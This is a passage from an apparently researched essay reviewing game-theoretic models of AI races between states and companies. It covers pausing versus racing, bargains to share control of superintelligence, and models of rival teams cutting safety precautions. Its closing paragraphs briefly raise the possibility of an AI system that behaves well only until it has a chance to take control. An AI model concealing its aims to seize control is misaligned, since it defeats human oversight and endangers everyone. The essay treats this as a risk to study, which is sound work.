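- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

A state may want to pause alone because it still has an 18 percent chance of winning the race with a safe AI. In the simple calculation, it had no such chance because a faction that held back alone always lost.

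An unequal contest can be harder to stop. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both states took the same precautions. When C is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses but the trailing state races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. In that range, fear of disaster alone would not persuade the trailing state to join a moratorium.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If a safe defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, equally capable states can sustain a joint pause once C reaches about 0.8. The 15 percent risk is also debatable. The paper cites median forecasts of human extinction that are often around 5 percent, but also surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38 to 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to disasters on that scale. With a 5 percent risk, a joint pause would require a C of at least about 2.9. The model also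 uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed it brings, so it cannot show what happens if cutting precautions is very dangerous but saves little time.

### What each side believes

Governments act on the danger they perceive, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that they are taking the danger from AI more seriously. It cites a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, an international declaration that year in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI, and the safety institutes that several governments have since set up. But most of this evidence predates Trump's return to office, and Rendall and colleagues find that his administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

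Holding back serves each side's interest only if both sides see the danger. Suppose winning is again worth 10 and disaster costs 90, but one government puts the risk at 20 percent and the other at 5 percent. The more optimistic government expects to gain by building even if the other holds back. The more worried government can foresee this and will want to build as well.

Even a state that takes the danger seriously may build superintelligence if it distrusts its rival. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to develop it and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. The United States also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. It will build, because 10 percent is less than 20. An agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent would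 reverse the decision.

Katzke and Futerman argue that such an agreement would not need perfect inspection. In their example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. So a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But they assume that mutual restraint is ten times as good as a mutual race. Under less favorable assumptions, a state might need more trust in its rival, such as the 44 percent in the simple calculation.

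China's intentions are therefore crucial. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that it is racing to superintelligence, and they do not find the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, an American crash program might start the race it was meant to win. But a secret program would leave few public signs, and some Chinese companies are openly ambitious. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that the head of Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

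*Against racing to AGI* argues that no state can be certain its rival will race no matter what, because the state's own restraint may influence the rival. The paper takes no position on what a state should do if it were certain.

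## The case for sharing control

So far, shared control has had a score of 60, without explanation. An even race with no danger of misalignment had the same score, so only that danger gave a faction a reason to prefer sharing. Supporters of sharing think this undervalues it. They argue that a guaranteed share is often worth more than an even chance of everything, so many factions should want to settle even if every AI were certain to work as intended.

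### Giving each side what it wants most

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two movements racing to build the first AGI, with the winner deciding what happens to wild nature. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each movement values its own victory at 100 and its rival's at 0. If they are equally matched, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

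They could do better by asking which parts of nature the ecologists care about most. Perhaps the ecologists value diversity and large, majestic animals more than the number of termites. The welfarists could then eliminate 60 percent of the wild animals that suffer, starting with insects that larger animals do not depend on, and keep some of every species. Some ecologists might even accept lifelike robots or simulations. Tomasik guesses such a deal would be worth about 60 to each side.

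Both sides gain because each gives up first what matters least to it. Tomasik illustrates this with a formula that links the ecologists' score, E, to the welfarists' score, W:

E = 100 − W²/100.

Raising the welfarists' score from 0 to 10 lowers the ecologists' score by only 1 point. When the welfarists score 50, the ecologists still score 75. The two scores are equal at about 62.

Some factions could come much closer to getting everything they want by sharing control. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, imagines that most people want a pleasant, familiar future, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the minority could have all the other galaxies within reach. Groups with different values can also share the same resources. For example, people who care only about bliss and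 people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society that is both blissful and wise.

Factions that seem similar may have less to offer each other. In another of the essay's examples, two people both care about worship but believe in different gods. No single act of worship would satisfy both, so each might gain more from a deal with an environmentalist. Similarly, two governments that each want to be the world's leading power can't both succeed, although they could easily both have safe and prosperous citizens.

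A faction can share control without respecting its rival's values. Tomasik, who wants to reduce suffering, has serious reservations about space colonization, but he would let others pursue it and hopes that in return they would guard against future suffering.

### Why a fight leaves room for a bargain

Fighting also uses up things that the two sides could have divided. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states go to war when both would be better off agreeing to the same result without the destruction. Suppose two states can either agree how to split $100 or each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

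More generally, suppose state A would win with probability p, and fighting would do harm worth a to A and b to B, measured as fractions of what is at stake. A prefers any share larger than p − a to fighting. B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than p + b. If fighting does any harm, both states prefer a deal between these limits. A dislike of risk widens the range, and if both states dislike risk, such deals exist even when fighting does no harm.

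The argument assumes the states can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thinks they usually can, if necessary by paying each other or taking turns. For example, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Wealth from AI would be easy to divide this way, but command of the most powerful system might not be. People also hold some values sacred, and Tomasik notes that offering them money to give one up can make them less willing to compromise. They are more open to exchanging one sacred value for another.

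States still go to war, partly because they may not trust each other to keep a bargain. Another reason is that they hide their strengths and weaknesses to get better terms, so they may disagree about who would win. If each state in the example is certain of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Rival AI projects also have reasons to keep their progress secret, so they too could easily overestimate their chances of winning.

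### A guaranteed share of an enormous prize

The research organization Forethought applies this reasoning to the United States and China in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). In its example, each country starts with 10 units of resources. If they compete, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other will fall to 1. Each has an even chance of winning. They could instead agree to take 5,000 units each.

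A country that valued every unit equally would hardly care whether it got the gamble or an even split, since the gamble yields 5,000.5 units on average. But the first 5,000 units may matter much more than the next 5,000. Forethought assumes that each tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable, which economists call logarithmic utility. Winning is then worth 4, because 10,000 is 10 to the fourth power, and losing is worth 0, because it leaves the country with 1 unit. The gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as having 100 units for certain. An even split gives each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

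Even a strong favorite should accept an even split under this assumption. If a country's chance of winning is p, the gamble is worth 4p, the same as having 10^(4p) units for certain. That is less than 5,000 units unless p is above about 92 percent. Both countries should therefore prefer an even split as long as each one's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent. This can hold even if both are quite overconfident. If each believed it had a 90 percent chance, it would value the gamble at about 4,000 units and still prefer half.

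These numbers depend heavily on the assumption about utility. If a country needed four times the resources to be twice as well off, the gamble would be worth about 2,550 units. An even split would still be better, but both countries would prefer it only if each had between about a 30 and a 70 percent chance of winning. The gamble's value also depends on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept 100 units, the gamble would be worth 1,000 units under logarithmic utility.

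*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) argues that people have diminishing returns to power as well as wealth. Most would rather be sure of controlling one life, their own, than take a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. That seems right for most people, but those who rise to lead countries and AI companies may be unusually fond of power. Bostrom also warned, according to *Superintelligence 28*, that returns might diminish less in the future, for example if resources could buy more years of life. Factions whose returns do not diminish at all gain nothing from certainty itself, but they may still gain by trading things that they and other factions value differently.

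### Settling before anyone knows who leads

Forethought argues that deals to share power depend on neither side knowing who will win, just as homeowners can insure against lightning only before it strikes. The table shows the smallest share of the 10,000 units that each country would accept at different odds of winning. The units left over after both minimums are met are what the countries gain by making a deal.

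| US chance of winning | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Suppose the odds are even today, but in a year both countries will learn that one of them has a 90 percent chance of winning. They have 9,800 units to divide if they settle now, but will have only 6,016 if they wait, whichever country turns out to be ahead. Forethought proves that, whatever the odds today, waiting never raises the expected gain from a deal if both sides agree on the odds and revise them rationally.

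A country that is ahead may want to wait because it can expect better terms later. But there is more to divide now than there will be later, so the country that is behind can offer its rival enough to make settling early worthwhile and still be better off than if they had waited.

Bostrom also saw an advantage in starting to collaborate while nobody knows who will benefit most. This is difficult because few people yet think the matter important. He suggested that supporters begin by promoting a "common good principle". The principle, quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, is that anyone who develops superintelligence should do so for everyone's benefit and follow ethical ideals that most people share.

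The AI principles from a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California include a version of this idea. In *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017), Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, compared it to the "veil of ignorance" of John Rawls and John Harsanyi, who thought a fair arrangement is one you would choose without knowing who you were going to be. Greene thought the principle was valuable mainly because it established an expectation "before anyone has a very strong, selfish interest in flouting it".

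Endorsing a principle is easy, however. One participant in the *Superintelligence 28* discussion predicted that everyone would support this one until somebody gained an advantage, and that the leader would then refuse to share. There is also less uncertainty about who will win than there was in 2017, because American companies are now ahead, though only by months. A lead that size makes a deal harder, but in Forethought's example there is still plenty to divide even when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning.

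A developer may also have reason to share even when it knows it is ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge by AI companies to give a large part of any enormous profits to good causes. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs. It makes winning less valuable compared with losing, so companies have less reason to cut precautions. In the paper's model, companies often still want to sign after learning who is ahead, because the leader also benefits from a lower risk of disaster.

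### Goals that nobody needs to fight over

Factions could also share control by giving everyone a say in what the AI tries to do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should begin by working out what humanity would want if people were wiser. As summarized later in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what people living today would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. It would act on those wishes to the extent that most people shared them.

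Yudkowsky wanted, among other things, to "avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight" over the AI's starting point. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were skilled enough to build a superintelligence that worked as intended, but afraid of ruining the future of Islam by mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building one. He would refuse to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice that he would also want them to follow. That rules out asking him to consider only Muslims. Instead, they ask him to include the whole world and find out what people would want if they knew more. Yudkowsky reached the same answer by asking what advice he would give the terrorists.

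The proposal might even appeal to factions that are certain they are right. The terrorists in the story accept it because they expect wiser people to embrace Islam, so they think they are giving up very little. An American who believes wiser people would choose liberal democracy could accept it for the same reason.

At least one faction would be mistaken, and a faction that worried it was the mistaken one might not take the risk. *Convergence and Compromise* doubts that reflection would bring everyone to the same view. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten meters will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. People today may agree as much as they do partly because they have not thought very far. If further reflection led them in different directions, Yudkowsky's AI would have little agreement to act on.

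Yudkowsky recognized that his proposal would not satisfy someone who simply wanted to own the world, and he did not know whether the more cautious projects would find something to fight over. Hostility makes agreement even harder. Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) imagines an American in a new cold war who is outraged at the idea of including "the evil Chinese". It adds that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, there would be no point in racing.

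The proposal also assumes that developers can give an AI a very complicated goal. Arbital describes it as something to try only if you are extremely confident that you can do this. Factions that cannot yet align an AI with their own values could not use the proposal to end a race today, but they could promise each other to adopt it later.

### Shares follow power

A bargain has to give each faction at least as much as it expects from fighting, so stronger factions get more. Tomasik concedes that, in this sense, "might makes right". Suppose the ecologists in his example have an 80 percent chance of winning and the welfarists 20 percent. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. With Tomasik's formula, the ecologists get about 88 points, 8 more than they expect from fighting, and the welfarists get about 34, which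 is 14 more. The weaker side gains more from the deal but still ends up with much less.

People with no chance of winning the race have no bargaining power, so a deal between Washington and Beijing might give them nothing. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Because she will share the danger if somebody builds a superintelligence, they argue that fairness entitles her to some of the benefits.

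She would then depend on the generosity of the powerful, who could easily afford to help her if they were rich enough. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to roughly 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5 percent of it would pay everyone alive $40,000 a year. Some factions may also bargain on behalf of others. Wild animals have no vote in Tomasik's example, but they benefit because the welfarists care about them. This doesn't protect an outsider whom no powerful faction cares about.

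Dividing shares according to power also gives factions a reason to seek more power before they negotiate. Tomasik expects concern for wild animals to grow, so he would not want the movement to help them to settle early for too little. He compares this choice to a startup deciding whether to sell, and notes that waiting can go badly. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. A country might race for better terms even if it never expected to dominate the world. An early deal removes this motive only if the shares stay the same when the balance of power changes.

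### Threats

When several powerful factions survive, they can threaten each other as well as trade. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, the animals may suffer. If he gives in, she spends the resources on things he considers worthless. By Bob's values, either outcome may be worse than if Alice had never had any power.

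If factions carry out even a few threats, they could destroy most of the gains from sharing. Suppose factions spend 5 percent of all resources on carrying out threats, and each unit spent this way does as much harm as 19 units spent elsewhere do good. The harm then cancels all the good from the other 95 percent. This is a serious danger for anyone who thinks that preventing terrible suffering matters much more than creating happiness, or that suffering takes fewer resources to create.

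Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Factions with better values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to less scrupulous ones. A law against extortion would help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure the factions would agree on one or that it would last. They say they have not studied the subject deeply, and that researchers hesitate to publish on it because spreading the idea could make threats more likely.

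The risk of extortion is a stronger reason to ban extortion in any agreement to share control than to try to win everything. A single winner would have no powerful rivals left to threaten it, so someone who fears extortion above all might prefer to gamble on that winner being decent rather than accept a guaranteed compromise among many factions. But the winner could be cruel, and nobody would be in a position to object.

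### Deals that fix mistakes in place

The best time to make a deal may come before the parties understand what they are giving away. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became enormously rich. Leaders who divided the resources of space before knowing what those resources were good for could make a similar mistake, and later generations might be unable to undo it.

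Gambling on victory could also make mistakes permanent, since a winner with no rivals may never have to reconsider its plans. Sharing control leaves at least two ways of life that people can compare. As a safeguard, Forethought also suggests that the parties could let a trusted future AI cancel a deal if it found that one side had badly misjudged the terms. They could also settle only the next 20 years and renegotiate afterward. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be.

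These safeguards weaken the protection a deal offers. If two countries have to renegotiate after 20 years, the stronger one can demand better terms, and both have a reason to race before the deadline. If a deal is easy to cancel, the loser cannot count on its share.

A limit on how much anyone can sign away may be a better compromise. Forethought mentions a cap of 10 percent of an individual's future resources. If the two countries adopted that cap, the winner would keep 9,000 units and hand over 1,000. With even odds and logarithmic utility, that deal is worth about 3,000 units to each country, compared with 100 if they race with no deal and 5,000 if they split everything evenly. Most of the benefit comes from not leaving the loser with almost nothing.

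## Why rivals cut precautions even when all of them lose by it

A misaligned AI would ruin the faction that built it along with everyone else, so every faction has its own reason to be careful. Competition can weaken that reason even among factions that fully understand the danger. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated the size of this effect using a model simple enough to solve by hand. Several later models extend theirs.

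### The 2013 model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Chance sets each team's capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then decides how careful to be, from s = 0 (no precautions) to s = 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

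c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. This is a shared hazard, meaning a risk of disaster that falls on every team whoever causes it.

The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1, the most capable team taking full precautions only ties with the least capable team taking none. If μ is much larger, a less capable team can rarely make up the difference by skipping precautions.

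A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, when a rival's safe victory is as good as the team's own, to 1, when it is as bad as disaster. On the 100-point scale used earlier, a government that scores a rival's victory at 20 has an enmity of 0.8, and a company that scores it at 90 has an enmity of 0.1. A team that would prefer disaster to a rival's victory has an enmity above 1, which the model leaves out.

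### Where the cutting stops

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Under this assumption, every team faces the same decision and chooses the same level of precautions, s.

To find that level, imagine that one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra victory gains it es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × es/μ. But the team's AI is now slightly more dangerous, which matters only if the team wins. That happens one time in n, so the expected cost is ε/n. The team has no reason to change its precautions when the gain equals the cost:

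es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

If the formula gives 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team gains by changing only its own choice.

When two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. In the model, each team wins half the time and half of its victories are safe, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time but always safely, for an expected payoff of 0.5. Competition therefore halves each team's expected payoff without making either more likely to win.

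The teams can't stay at full precautions, because each would be tempted to cut. If one team lowers its precautions to 0.82, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 67 percent and its payoff rises to 0.54, while its rival's payoff falls to 0.33. The rival's best reply is to go down to 0.70, the first team's best reply to that is 0.62, and so on toward 0.5. Once both reach 0.5, neither team gains by cutting further. A team that went down to 0.4 alone would win about 60 percent of the time, but its payoff would fall to 0.24.

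Precautions don't fall to zero, because the gain from another cut, es/μ, shrinks as s falls, while the loss stays at 1/n.

With five teams, each chooses s = 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. Each team's expected payoff is 0.04, compared with 0.2 if all took full precautions. A team that wins only one race in five rarely suffers from its own carelessness, so it has less reason to be careful. Later models refine this account of how the number of competitors matters, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews some of them.

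### How enmity drives the race

With two teams and μ = 1, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises precautions from 0.5 to 1 and removes the risk. With five teams, the same change leaves a 60 percent risk, and enmity would have to fall to 0.2 to remove it.

Enmity in this sense can exist without hatred. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) points out that it also depends on what the technology does. Even bitter rivals have little reason to cut corners on the next fighter jet, because coming second would do them little harm. They have much more reason to do so when the technology might let the winner dominate everyone.

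Low enmity in the 2013 model already represents a disaster being far worse than defeat, though *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* presents this idea as an advance on that model. A state that scores a safe victory at 1, a safe defeat at 0 and a disaster at −9 has an enmity of 0.1, because, compared with a safe victory, it loses 1 point in a safe defeat and 10 in a disaster. In the example above, two equally matched states with this enmity would take full precautions. The cases for holding back and for racing therefore differ partly in the value they assume for e.

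Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Sharing the prize also reduces enmity, as in the pledge that Bova and colleagues studied. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 promise to give half the prize to causes that each values half as much as keeping the money. Winning is now worth 0.75 and losing 0.25, because the loser cares somewhat about the winner's donations. The gap between winning and losing is two-thirds of the gap between winning and disaster, so enmity has in effect fallen from 1 to 0.67. Precautions rise to 0.75 and the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 25 percent. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.38, even though the winner gives away half the prize.

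### Why knowledge can make a race more dangerous

One might expect teams to behave more sensibly if they knew where they stood. In the 2013 model they usually behave worse.

Suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, a team with capability c chooses precautions of s = c/2. The strongest possible team is only as careful as a team that knows neither capability, and all the others are less careful. A weak team will probably lose, so it seldom faces the danger it adds by cutting precautions, but the cut still improves its odds of winning. Stronger teams also face more pressure to cut. Because they use part of their advantage on safety, the teams' scores are closer together, and a cut of 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by two percentage points instead of one. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its precautions average only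 one-third, and the average risk of disaster is 67 percent.

Now suppose that both teams know both capabilities. With an enmity of 1, the weaker team gets nothing from its rival's safe victory, so it would give up all its precautions if that let it win. To stay in front, the leader needs a score at least as high as its rival would have with no precautions, so its own precautions can be as large as its lead but no larger. A team that is 0.3 ahead takes precautions of 0.3. The average lead is one-third, so the risk is again 67 percent.

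A less hostile rival would stop cutting sooner, which lets the leader be more careful. The general formula is

s = lead/e,

up to a maximum of 1. A lead as large as the enmity therefore restores full safety. This is a formal version of the political argument that a lead buys time for safety. It also shows how much a bitter rivalry weakens that argument, because a leader needs twice the lead to be fully safe when enmity is 1 as when it is 0.5.

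The table gives the risk of disaster in four races, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, and only for these teams does halving enmity remove it. The race determines whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's. A team that knows only its own takes large risks when it is weak, but weak teams seldom win when skill matters a lot (μ = 4). Teams that know everyone's take large risks when their capabilities are close, which happens more often.

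Companies and governments will always know something about themselves, but they can choose how much to reveal. The 2013 results suggest that bitter rivals should keep their progress secret if skill matters more than cutting corners. But a model without agreements leaves out some drawbacks of secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues note that it can make trust harder to build. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model in which two firms can slow down or speed up over time, hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain.

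The advice also depends on an extreme assumption. In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Real research involves more luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore give a team that is ahead by d a chance of winning equal to

1 / (1 + exp(−md)),

where exp is the exponential function and m measures how decisive a lead is. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 73 percent chance of winning if m is 10, and 99 percent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 one.

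More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in precautions improves a team's odds more. In one simulated race with an enmity of 0.9, knowing each other's capabilities makes rivals more dangerous when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, but safer when it is below that. At 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. When luck matters more, rivals who know they are close gain less by cutting corners and quickly become more careful. Rivals who know they are far apart have little reason to compete. Those who can't see each other's capabilities keep taking risks in case they are behind.

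Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that rush, but in 1957 public information started a race. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite program that he had been content to run slowly. Both cases fit the model, but they are mainly evidence of how fast the two countries built things, and less of how much safety either gave up.

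The history of the atomic bomb is better evidence on decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take. It spent heavily on the project and later went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists were still worried.

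*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, applies this to AI. If developers can reach transformative AI by running known methods on more computers, everyone can see what a lead in computing power is worth, and the race is decisive. The race is less decisive if they need new ideas that anyone might have. Confident predictions that transformative AI is close and that developers know how to build it could therefore make a race more dangerous, even if the predictions are wrong.

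### Laggards who gamble

In the 2013 model, a larger lead never makes the race more dangerous when everyone's capability is public. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a larger lead can increase the danger if a trailing state can act before it is ready.

In their model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. Knowledge has three levels, and in each period a state may move up one level. At the third level, it can use the technology without any risk. Before that, it can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. A state at the second level can also deploy a weaker version, which it understands better. A more powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides.

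Even two evenly matched states may deploy the technology before it is safe. Suppose enmity is 0.6, both states are at the second level, and the weaker version has a 50 percent chance of ending the race, either by winning it or by causing a disaster. If both wait, each has a 50 percent chance of losing, for an average loss of 0.3. Deploying now has a 50 percent chance of ending the race, so it can spare a state up to half of that loss, or 0.15. Each state would therefore rather deploy than wait if the chance of disaster is below 15 percent.

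A state that has fallen behind is more likely to lose if it waits, but it can only deploy an AI system it barely understands. If defeat would be terrible and the system has a good chance of working, the state will take the risk and deploy it. If the state catches up, it becomes more careful, because it can deploy an equally powerful system with less risk. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader. But if defeat would be only moderately bad, or the system would probably fail, the state that is behind waits. The race is then safer while that state is behind and becomes more dangerous as it catches up.

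Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace in which the danger comes from runners who are behind but could still win by taking a shortcut. Runners who are level won't risk disqualification, and runners who are far behind give up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency to cut precautions among people who fell behind in a simple two-player race.

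The leader may respond by taking more risk too. A disaster would harm both states, so the leader has a reason to finish the race before the laggard's gamble causes one.

This complicates the argument for widening America's lead over China. Widening a small lead to a moderate one could make China more reckless, and only a lead large enough to make China stop trying would reliably reduce the danger. But this conclusion depends on how often a country that is behind can win by taking more risk. In the model, a weak version of the AI can win outright even against a better-informed rival. If only the most advanced AI could bring a decisive advantage, the country behind would have less to gain by rushing out an inferior one.

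Stafford and colleagues consider whether other countries should help the laggard catch up or help the leader pull away, but they think reducing enmity may be a better option. In their model, lower enmity never makes a race more dangerous, while the effects of most other changes depend on the circumstances.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

Safety research may not reduce the danger from cutting precautions, because people often respond to a safer activity by taking more risk, as some drivers do when they wear seatbelts. This response, called risk compensation, usually cancels only part of the benefit. Stafford and colleagues show that in a race it can outweigh the benefit, so that safety research increases the overall risk.

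In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version a state can build has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, neither state uses it. They wait, and if the trailing state catches up, both use the weaker version. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both states immediately use the most powerful version they have.

If researchers reduce that risk from 22 to 15 percent, the overall chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the model, rises from about 4 percent to about 16 percent. It rises because the technology is now just safe enough for both states to use. Once they are using it, further safety improvements reduce the danger. Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available, so the higher risk doesn't come from a failure to coordinate.

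Fully autonomous weapons could follow this pattern. Major powers have so far kept humans involved in decisions partly because they fear horrific mistakes. A modest improvement in reliability might persuade governments to deploy weapons that are still quite dangerous. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing small safety advances until they add up to a large one, or work on making less powerful versions safer.

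The research group Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive tool for exploring a related model, argues that risk compensation has limits. A company that takes care to limit its risks may use a safety breakthrough to build something more powerful, but one already working at the limit of what it can build can't do this, so the breakthrough makes its AI safer. The group thinks competition could plausibly cancel the whole benefit of a safety advance, but that the advance is highly unlikely in practice to leave the world worse off than if nobody had discovered it. In the group's model, a safety advance makes the world worse off only under restrictive assumptions.

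Safety research is therefore most reliably useful when rivals are already reckless. If they are still holding back from a dangerous technology, a small advance in safety may remove their reason for restraint.

### Testing the assumptions

In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness matters, for example because both sides carry out dangerous tests. If overall safety is the average of the two teams' precautions, a winning team gets only half the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them. With μ = 1, e = 1 and no information about capabilities, each team takes precautions of only 0.25, and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent. The 2013 model therefore probably understates the problem if losing projects can also produce a dangerous AI.

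The race model may overstate the problem by treating every precaution as a handicap. Miles Brundage raised this objection to Bostrom's version, saying in *Superintelligence 28* that safety and capability "may be synergistic rather than trading off against each other" if AI is designed to work closely with people. He thought the model was probably useful mainly for testing assumptions and inspiring richer models.

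The model can accommodate part of this objection. Suppose that each unit of precautions costs a team only k units of speed, so that its score is c − ks. The same reasoning as before gives

s = μ/(ken).

Halving the performance a team loses by taking precautions therefore has the same effect as halving enmity. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, either change removes the risk completely. If precautions leave performance unchanged or improve it, k is zero or negative and every team takes all of them.

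One participant in the *Superintelligence 28* discussion replied that this shouldn't change anyone's priorities, because developers will pursue safety anyway when it is worthwhile for them, so people should concentrate on cases where it isn't. That is reasonable advice, but it doesn't answer Brundage's question about how common those cases are.

Competition probably weakens some precautions more than others. Training an AI system to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so a company would do it with or without rivals. Months of extra testing mostly delay a release. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that the loss of usefulness is only one predictor of whether a precaution is politically feasible, so modeling the choice as a tradeoff between safety and usefulness works well in some situations and poorly in others.

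We can expect companies to adopt precautions that help them compete, but competition discourages slow or expensive ones that don't. The strength of Brundage's objection depends on how much of the danger only those slow or expensive precautions would remove. The objection is strong if a system that behaves well in ordinary use is also unlikely to seek power. But if a system might behave well only until it had a chance to take control, finding that out could require slow, expensive work that a company in a close race would be tempted to skip.

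## How much of the danger comes from the contest

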